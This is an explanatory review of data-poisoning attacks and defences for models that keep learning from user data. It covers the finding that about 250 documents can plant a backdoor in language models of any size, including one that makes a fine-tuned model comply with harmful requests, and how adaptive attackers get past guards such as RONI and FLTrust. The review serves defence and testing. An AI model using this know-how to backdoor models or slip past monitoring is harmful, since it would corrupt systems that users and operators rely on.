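The researchers built the feedback records themselves and didn't attack a live product. Each vote is unremarkable, but two hundred requests to flip a coin would also look odd to anyone who read one user's votes together. However, the several wordings of the request that they tried worked about as well.

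### When 250 documents are enough

The false-news experiment also showed that diluting the poison with clean data may not help much. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern on a far larger scale. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

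The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor at any model size, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, or roughly one document per billion tokens.

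This is a problem for any defence that relies on the attacker's share of the data being small. Under most of the guarantees described so far, a small share can do only a small amount of damage. By the formula for a running mean with a threshold of 3, a share of 0.00016% could shift the mean by about five millionths of a standard deviation, which seems safe. But in these experiments the backdoor worked just as well as the honest data grew, even though the attacker's share shrank and the guarantee appeared to improve.

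The likely explanation is that the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so the attacker supplies every example of how to respond to it. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that, when the poison consists of votes, ordinary feedback on other subjects pulls the model in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel it.

The number of false alarms grows with the data. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model would have read about 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.27% of them would produce about 700,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, someone would still have to find them among the false alarms. A limit on each contributor also grows with the data if the operator sets it as a percentage. On a service that learns from ten million updates, even a cap of 0.01% per account allows one account to send a thousand.

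The main experiment tested a very narrow backdoor planted during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The poisoned documents would also be fairly easy to spot, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in other settings too, including with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that shapes a model's behaviour, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests.

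For some kinds of damage, 250 items may not be enough. An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everyone has to outweigh honest data on the same subject, and the attacks on spam filters and film reviews used 3% of the data. Backdoors can also fade. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A model that keeps learning might eventually lose such a backdoor, unless the attacker keeps sending a few more poisoned examples.

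## What can be proved against an attacker who adapts?

Researchers have proved limits on the harm an adaptive attacker can do to simple learners, such as a running mean or a linear classifier. Proofs also exist for neural networks, but they usually hold only for very small amounts of poisoned data or require changes that add a lot of computation to training. Most also assume a fixed dataset instead of a stream.

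### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm from any attack in a stated class, including attacks nobody has tried. The class is defined by how many updates the attacker controls, what those updates can contain and what the attacker can see. The limit doesn't apply to attacks outside the class. If the limit is far above the damage from the most harmful known attack, the proof may have set it higher than necessary, or testers may have missed a more harmful attack.

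*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines a method as sound if it certifies only true claims, and complete if it certifies every true claim. Most methods that run at a useful scale are sound but incomplete, so a model without a certificate may still be safe.

### The attack as a long game

Bose and colleagues treat an attack on an online learner as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the model's current parameters, θ. At each step the attacker sees θ and prepares a data point z, which must lie in the accepted region A. The learner receives that point with probability ε and an honest one otherwise, then updates its parameters to θ′. The attacker tries to maximise the long-run average of the harm ℓ(θ), which depends on the current parameters.

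There are far too many strategies to check one by one. Bose and colleagues use duality, which replaces the search for the attacker's best strategy with a search for the lowest ceiling on all strategies. Choose any function λ that gives each state a score. No attacker's long-run average harm can then exceed

$$\max_{\theta,\; z\in A}\Big[\,\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\,\lambda(\theta') - \lambda(\theta)\Big]$$

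The bound holds because the average score is the same before and after each step once the process has settled, so the two λ terms cancel on average. The average harm therefore equals the average of the bracket, which can't exceed the bracket's maximum. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, but some give much lower bounds than others. A good λ is high in states where the model is far from correct. Honest data tend to move the model out of those states, so the score falls and offsets some of the harm.

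For a running mean, the harm is the squared distance from the true mean and λ is a quadratic function. Bose and colleagues have a computer find the best quadratic in many dimensions, but the one-dimensional case can be worked out by hand. Measure everything in standard deviations from the honest mean, let the guard accept honest updates and anything else up to k, and choose λ(θ) = θ²/η, where η is the learning rate. The average squared error is then at most

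$$(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon^2k^2 + \eta\,(\varepsilon k^2 + 1 - \varepsilon)$$

The first term comes mostly from the attacker's steady push, and the second from the random variation caused by learning one item at a time. With a 10% share, a threshold of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the bound is 0.107, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.327 standard deviations. An attacker who ignores the model and sends 3 every time causes a typical error of 0.314. Watching the model therefore gains the attacker almost nothing in this case, which would be hard to establish by testing.

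### How well do the bounds work in practice?

Bose and colleagues also use the bound to design learners. They choose the learner's settings on similar problems and then apply them to a new one, because an operator rarely knows the honest distribution in advance.

In the first experiment, the learner estimated means in 20 dimensions, and the defence added random noise to each update. The team shaped the noise using ten simulated distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report that the defence did significantly better than no defence across a range of learning rates and attacker shares. This is puzzling, because in the one-dimensional calculation above, extra noise can only raise the bound.

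The second experiment used linear classifiers on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The defence was regularisation, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero so that they can't grow without limit. For handwritten digits, the team chose the learning rate and regularisation strength on pairs such as 4 and 9, then tested those settings on 1 and 7. They tried three attacks, two that followed the gradient of the harm and one that flipped labels, and the damage always stayed below the certificate.

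The third experiment is the closest to a chatbot that learns from ratings. The team trained a reward model on HelpSteer, a public set of prompts and answers with human scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A language model called BERT turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model predicted the score from them. Badly chosen settings gave high certificates and left the model open to the attacks, so a high certificate was a useful warning.

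Only the last linear layer learns in that experiment, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. They also take the accepted region as given and fixed. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a guard whose baseline moves, although one could in principle add the baseline to the state and bound both together. The bound also concerns average harm, so a model that behaves terribly for an hour each month could still have a good average.

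### Regret when some rounds are poisoned

Another line of work does not assume that the honest data come from a fixed distribution. It measures a learner by its regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single model.

Ordinary regret bounds already allow an adversary to choose the data, but they depend on the largest gradient, so one enormous outlier can ruin them. van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, count only the honest rounds, S:

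$$R_T = \sum_{t\in S}\big[f_t(\theta_t) - f_t(u)\big]$$

Here f_t is the loss in round t, θ_t is the learner's model and u is the fixed model it is compared with. The attacker can corrupt any m rounds by any amount. The learner must be given an upper bound on m, but it isn't told which rounds are corrupted.

Their guard keeps a list of the m + 1 longest gradients so far, including the new one and any it has rejected. It rejects the new gradient if it is more than twice as long as the shortest on the list. At most m entries can be poisoned, so at least one is honest. The shortest entry is therefore no longer than G, the length of the longest honest gradient, and the guard rejects any gradient longer than 2G.

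The factor of two limits how many honest updates the guard loses. Each rejected gradient joins the list, and after m + 1 rejections the shortest entry must have at least doubled. The threshold quickly catches up with the honest data, so the total cost of rejecting honest updates doesn't keep growing with the length of the stream. (The list starts out full of zeros, so the learner gets nothing from the first m updates.)

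With online gradient descent and convex losses, the regret is at most

$$2DG\big(\sqrt{T} + 2m + \sqrt{m} + 2\big)$$

where T is the number of rounds and D is the greatest distance between two models the learner may choose. Over a million rounds, 100 outliers raise this bound by about a fifth and 1,000 triple it, while 10,000 make it 21 times as large. The bound allows for poison that the guard accepts, so it doesn't depend on the guard catching every attack.

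Van Erven and colleagues prove that, for any learner, m outliers can cause an expected regret of at least DGm/4, so worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of outliers. A learner can therefore tolerate about √T outliers before they dominate the regret, which is 0.1% of a million updates but 0.01% of a hundred million. If the attacker controls a constant share of the updates, part of the error never goes away, just as there is a minimum error when estimating a mean from contaminated data.

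This limit does not apply in one setting, where gradients are drawn independently from one distribution and outliers are defined as the longest few per cent. The extra regret then grows only slightly faster than √T, even though the number of outliers grows in proportion to T. This setting fits faulty sensors better than attackers, who can send gradients of ordinary length.

*LEARN* (2024) drops the requirement to know the number of outliers. It also bounds dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a model that can change over time. This comparison is fairer when the data drift, because even the best fixed model may then be poor.

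### Why it matters who picks the poisoned rounds

A learner can tolerate much more poisoned data if the attacker doesn't choose which rounds to corrupt. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study online linear regression, in which the learner sees an input, predicts a number and then sees the answer. The attacker may choose every input after watching the learner, but can corrupt the answer only in rounds selected at random. Each round is selected with probability ε, which must be below one half.

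Their algorithm's average squared error, measured against the uncorrupted answers, eventually falls to the order of

$$\sigma^2\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where σ measures the ordinary noise in honest answers. With a 10% share, the typical error is about 0.15σ before constants. It doesn't depend on how widely the correct answers vary, which matters if, say, house prices range over millions but honest valuations differ by only a few thousand. Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on minimising a convex loss can avoid that dependence in general, and this includes regression with Huber's loss.

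The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker chooses which rounds to corrupt. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's ratings concern one rare disease. An attacker who can corrupt any 1% of ratings can corrupt all of these, leaving no honest data on the disease. If the corrupted 1% were chosen at random, about 99% of the ratings on the disease would still be honest.

Chen and colleagues show that the same problem arises if the attacker can change the inputs in the corrupted rounds. This is closer to what an ordinary user can do, since someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually wrote the question too.

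### Limiting what one record can do

Some guarantees limit how much any one record can change the result, so they hold even if no one identifies the poisoned records. For example, replacing one value in a set of 10,000 values between −3 and 3 changes the average by at most 0.0006, and replacing 100 changes it by at most 0.06.

Differential privacy limits the effect of one record on probabilities. Its inventors wanted to stop anyone from learning about a person by studying a model trained on that person's data. The learner adds random noise, so that changing one record makes any possible outcome at most e^γ times as likely. (Privacy researchers usually write ε for γ, but ε already means the attacker's share.) Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the same limit to an attacker. Changing m records one after another multiplies the factor m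 times:

$$P(\text{bad outcome}\mid m\text{ poisoned}) \le e^{m\gamma}\,P(\text{bad outcome}\mid\text{clean})$$

The table takes γ = 0.1, a fairly strict setting, and a bad outcome that has a 1% chance with clean data.

| Poisoned records | Highest possible chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 40 | 55% |
| 47 or more | no limit |

The bound weakens quickly because each additional record multiplies the allowed chance instead of adding to it. With 47 records, or 0.0047% of a dataset of a million, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. At γ = 1, five records are enough to do this. A common weaker form of differential privacy also allows a small probability of failure, which loosens the bound further.

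Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded once they could poison enough records. Their attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so the real protection may be better than the table suggests. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) obtains tighter bounds by tracking a curve of privacy settings instead of a single one. It also covers attackers who alter both the training data and the input to the finished model.

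The formula assumes that the attacker chooses the poison without seeing the random noise. In online learning, an attacker who watches the model between updates learns something about that noise. The bound holds against this attacker only if the privacy guarantee covers every version of the model they see and allows later records to depend on earlier versions. The guarantee also has to cover everything one person sends, because otherwise an account with 50 records counts as 50 in the formula instead of one.

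### Many models and a vote

Another way to limit each record's influence is to divide the data among many models, so that each record affects only one, and have the models vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least 2m + 1 votes, m poisoned records can't change the result, because each can change at most one vote and so narrow the lead by at most two.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) proves such a bound for an ensemble of 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies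 in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single copy.

The number of models caps this guarantee, however much data there is. With five million examples, 500 models could still certify at most about 249 poisoned ones, or 0.005%. That looks worse, but a fixed count may be the more relevant guarantee, given that Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with a near-constant number of documents. (They poisoned the pretraining of a single model, so the similarity between their 250 and this 249 is a coincidence.)

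An attacker gains nothing by choosing the records one at a time if the honest data stay the same, since the proof covers every possible set of changes. But the guarantee's limit on changed records applies to the whole history of the data. If the ensemble never discarded any data, an attacker who got one record a day into a different model's share would reach that limit in about eight months.

The results were weaker for human preferences between chatbot answers, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 models. An ensemble that size can't certify against more than nine poisoned records. With nine, plain voting guaranteed the first token of 10–46% of answers, depending on the model. A run-off vote raised this to 42–62%, but the guaranteed part of an answer still averaged no more than 1.3 tokens. They also used an existing attack to poison 10% of the preference data, far more than the proof covers.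 The ensemble cut the attack's success rate from as much as 49% to below 6%, so it seems to be considerably safer than the proof guarantees, at least against that attack.

Splitting the data also leaves each model with less training data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), dividing one dataset's labels among 100 models lowered accuracy on clean data to just over 20%. The paper's method generally restored it to 70–80%. But when both labels and links could be poisoned, the data supported only about ten models, which gave hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned item.

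Plain voting assumes that a single bad record can flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand, which can reduce the number of models needed. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified up to 26.5% more label changes at the median than 1,000 models did under the old assumption. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the guarantee covers only attackers who change nothing but labels.

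### Following every step of training

The third approach to neural networks, described earlier, keeps a single model and bounds its parameters at every training step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that these bounds can become too loose to be useful within a few steps, especially when there are more than two classes.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids that loss of precision by writing the poison, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact limit on the harm. The certificate covers an attacker who sees the parameters at every step and adapts to them. So far the method works only for small linear models, and each result holds for one random starting point and one order of the data.

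Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of label changes needed to alter one prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known method solves every such problem efficiently, and there may never be one, so they compute upper and lower limits on that number instead.

### Models that learn one task after another

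Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a learner that trains on a series of datasets, called tasks, and keeps its model close to the previous one at each new task. Their attacker knows the current model and dataset. They prove that no method of this kind can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and can push the data in a consistent direction. The learner can't reliably tell such a push from a real change between tasks.

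They do have a guarantee when poisoned tasks are rare. Their guard compares the model's last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of earlier tasks. If the result is unusually large, it discards both updates, because it can't tell which one was poisoned. For linear regression with poisoned labels, the final error is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{T}$$

where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number. Twice as many poisoned tasks require four times as many tasks overall for the same bound. If 10% of tasks are always poisoned, K²/T equals T/100, which grows as training continues and so guarantees nothing.

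In their experiments, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks. The guard detected every attack on two image datasets, and on the dataset where they used a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The attacks produced clear spikes in the guard's score, but an attacker who knew how the guard worked could try smaller changes. For linear regression, the theorem also covers these smaller changes, but only when poisoned tasks are rare.

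## What should surround the guard, and how should it be tested?

A guard needs data that attackers can't influence, because the stream alone is often not enough to tell whether an ordinary-looking update does harm. The operator also has to limit what each account can contribute and be able to undo what the model has learned. A test of the whole system should measure how far an attacker who knows the rules can move the model over a long period.

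### Testing what an update does

The most direct check is to train on an update and see whether the model gets worse. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) introduced this as Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, the system draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from an existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this for five random draws and rejects the email if the average harm is too great.

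RONI distinguished spam stuffed with ordinary words from normal spam without error. Each attack email made the filter stop recognising at least 6.8 legitimate messages on average, while none of 120 normal spam emails made it miss more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those numbers separated the two groups.

One email's effect is visible in a training set of 21, where it makes up about 5% of the data, but would be very hard to measure in a set of 10,000. But using such a small set means that RONI measures the effect on a model trained on far less data than the real one, and it could miss poison that works only in combination with other poison.

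It also failed against the focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular future email. The attack emails contain words the attacker expects in the target, such as the names of a rival bidder's products, and the 50 test messages may not contain those words. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the target emails, even when the attacker guessed only 30% of their words.

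A larger random test set doesn't help much. If one request in 10,000 concerns the targeted subject, a trusted set of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none. Operators can write extra tests for subjects that an attacker might choose, but they can't think of them all.

RONI needs up to ten training runs per email, which takes little compute for a filter that counts words but is impractical for a large language model. Developers of large models can test a whole batch of updates at once, but they can't tell from a bad result which update caused it.

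### Comparing updates with a trusted direction

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data in federated learning without testing each contribution separately. The server trains on about 100 clean examples of its own, and the resulting update, g₀, serves as a reference. Each contributor's update gᵢ receives a trust score:

$$w_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

An update that points away from the reference counts for nothing. The server rescales the others to the length of g₀ and averages them by trust score:

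$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

The rescaling stops contributors from gaining influence by sending huge updates. Without it, attackers who inflated their updates raised the error on handwritten digits from 5% to 94%.

Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust. With 20% of contributors malicious, FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 was 20%, compared with 69% for the trimmed mean and 82% for the median under the same attack. A plain average with no attackers had an error of 16%. Because the reference doesn't come from the contributors, the defence can work without an honest majority. FLTrust withstood this attack with at least 40% of contributors malicious on every dataset, and 60% on some.

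They prove an error bound for any number of attackers, but it requires a convex loss and grows as √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of trusted examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, the bound is far too loose to be useful, so the experiments are better evidence.

FLTrust fails when the trusted examples are unrepresentative. The table shows its error under the adaptive attack as one class takes up more of the trusted set.

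| Trusted examples from one class | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 6% | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, a 90% error is no better than guessing. At 80% bias, the CIFAR-10 model did that badly even without an attack.

Cao and colleagues suggest that employees could supply the trusted data, as Google's staff did by typing on its phone keyboard. But employees may not write like customers. If some honest users write in a dialect no employee uses, their updates could point in a direction unrelated to the reference and receive almost no weight.

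### Limiting each account

Capping each account's contributions requires no trusted data. Suppose a service learns from 10 million ratings a month and accepts at most 20 from each account. An attacker needs 5,000 accounts to supply 1% of the ratings, but only 13 to supply 250, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The cap makes it harder to outvote honest users but does little against attacks that need only a fixed number of examples.

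The operator should apply the cap after any resampling, because resampling can multiply an attacker's share. Even then, the cap is only as strong as the sign-up checks. Requiring a verified phone number or a paid subscription makes fake accounts more expensive, but it also excludes feedback from honest people who have neither. The cap itself discards data from the most active honest users.

### Waiting before learning

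An operator could hold every update for, say, two weeks before applying it, then delete those from accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. The operator could also compare the queued updates with one another. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. Each sample might look unremarkable alone, but a cluster of near-copies would be easier to spot in the queue.

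The model is then always two weeks out of date. Delay also doesn't help if no new evidence appears in that time, for example when nobody notices a false fact until the model starts repeating it.

Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to anomaly detection for security teams, recommends freezing updates when drift looks abnormal and having an analyst approve large changes to the baseline. It suggests an alert when a key feature shifts by more than 20%, but gives no measurements to support that figure. The reference point for measuring the shift matters at least as much as the threshold. If an attacker raises a feature by 5% a week, a system that compares each week with the last will never raise the alert, while one that compares each week with the original baseline will raise it after the fourth increase.

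### Keeping a slower model for comparison

A baseline fixed at the start eventually goes out of date, so the operator can instead keep a reference model that learns more slowly than the live one. The operator gives both models the same test questions, and learning stops if their answers differ too much.

In the running-mean example, a slow-drift attacker who sent every update moved the mean 3 standard deviations in 100 updates. Suppose a reference mean moves 0.1% of the way towards the live mean at each update, and an alarm sounds if the two are more than 1 standard deviation apart. The attacker can quickly move the live mean by almost 1 standard deviation, but then has to wait for the reference, which follows at only 0.001 standard deviations per update. Moving the live mean by 3 standard deviations now takes about 2,000 updates.

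The attack is then twenty times slower but still succeeds. Legitimate drift faster than 0.001 per update will also eventually set off the alarm. For a model more complicated than a running mean, the comparison can miss changes on any subject the test questions don't cover.

### Going back to a saved version

Once the operator discovers an attack, they can reload a version of the model from before it began and retrain on the remaining honest data. They must also restore the guard's baseline, or the guard may keep accepting the same poison.

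This works only if a clean version still exists. A developer who released a model every five hours and kept each version for 30 days would have 144 versions, none of which would help against poisoning that began 60 days ago. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique called poison forensics, which traces a detected attack back to the training samples that caused it. It could help date the attack if the operator recorded what the model learned from and when. The model also loses everything useful it has learned since the clean version unless it is retrained on the honest data from that period, and retraining on months of data may be expensive.

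### One kind of poison is not enough for a test

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, show how much a test's result depends on the kind of contamination. They trained 11 detectors on normal data from SWaT, the Singapore water plant, after contaminating the data in one of three ways:

- They added random readings recorded during attacks and treated them as normal.
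- They added the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- They added random noise to some of the normal readings.

The amount of contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. Noise made little difference to any of the 11 detectors, so testing with noise alone would have made all of them look robust. Random attack readings did the most damage overall, and even at 1% they cut the F1 score of three detectors by more than half. The attack readings closest to normal were often less harmful in small amounts, but at 10% they severely damaged some detectors.

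| Detector | F1 with clean data | Lowest F1 with contamination |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that reads sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a point's surroundings with its neighbours') | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest (separates points by random splits) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (a robust Mahalanobis distance) | 0.73 | 0.60 |

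The neighbour-based detectors did well when trained on clean data but did worst of all when trained on contaminated data. Attack readings in the training set make similar attacks look normal, much as one poisoned photograph could let an attacker past a face-recognition system that compared each new face with the closest stored sample. The test may exaggerate this weakness. Most of the data was split at random, so some of the attack readings injected into the training set were probably recorded within seconds of those in the test set.

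PCA held up much better here than against the poison used by Rubinstein and colleagues, probably because they designed it for PCA, whereas Ozbek and colleagues used the same contamination for every detector. The minimum covariance determinant degraded more than PCA did, even though it is a robust method. The isolation forest was perfectly stable but missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data.

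After each contamination, the team reset every detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, an advantage a real operator may not have.

### Setting up the test

A test of a guard should first state what share of the updates the attacker controls, on average and in the worst hour, and what the attacker knows. A sensible default is to assume the attacker knows the guard's rule and thresholds and can watch the live model, but can't see the trusted test data.

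The testers should then design attacks for that particular guard. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defences, because new ones often look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen kind of attack. It would be better still to have a separate team attack the guard and to report how long they spent on it. If the guard has a certificate, the report should give both the proven limit on damage and the worst damage the team achieved.

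The main result is the total displacement at the end of a long run, measured on the behaviour the attacker wanted to change. The time to the first alarm and the damage done by then also matter. Testers should count rejected honest updates separately for each group of users, since the average can be low even when the guard rejects most of one group's honest updates. They should also replay data from a period of known change and measure how long the model takes to adapt.

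Here is an example report for an imaginary shared spam filter, with invented figures. The filter receives a million updates over 90 days, and an attacker sends 1% of them to make the filter block one supplier's invoices. The fixed attack is designed without regard to the guard, while the adaptive attack is the most damaging one that a separate team found in two weeks.

| Measure | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
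|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned updates rejected | – | 96% | 3% |
| All legitimate mail blocked, day 90 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Supplier's invoices blocked, day 90 | 0.5% | 2% | 34% |
| First alarm | none | day 2 | day 61 |
| Supplier's invoices blocked at first alarm | – | 1% | 22% |
| Honest updates rejected, English (97% of mail) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Honest updates rejected, other languages | 7% | 7% | 9% |
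| Days to catch up with a real change (3 without the guard) | 9 | 9 | 14 |

This guard stops 96% of the poison in the fixed attack but almost none in the adaptive attack, and the overall figure for blocked mail barely shows the damage. The operator should add invoices to the trusted test set and keep saved versions for well over two months. A two-week quarantine would have helped only if something other than this alarm had exposed the attack. The guard also needs a better baseline for mail in other languages, even without an attack.

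### What official guidance recommends

Vassilev and colleagues' March 2025 taxonomy for the US standards institute describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that data cleaning is less effective against stealthy backdoors than against attackers who control a large share of the data. It suggests combining cleaning with access controls and with records of where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it. The advice is voluntary, and organisations must decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

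*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, applies more directly to models that learn from users. The agencies call for fresh testing whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and for that input to meet the same security standards as the original training data. They also recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, and a digital signature on every revision of the data. These records would make rollback much easier, but they wouldn't identify poisoned data, because a malicious user's rating can carry a valid signature.

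Two other parts of the advice fit this problem less well. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data, but an operator who deletes it loses evidence that could help trace an attack. Quarantining it away from the training data seems safer. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, a summary of the document, the guidance also distinguishes drift from poisoning by whether the change is gradual, so a slow-drift attack would look like ordinary drift.

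In March 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries expanded their advice on AI supply chains, which lists data poisoning as a risk, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. In May CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners published guidance on adopting AI agents.
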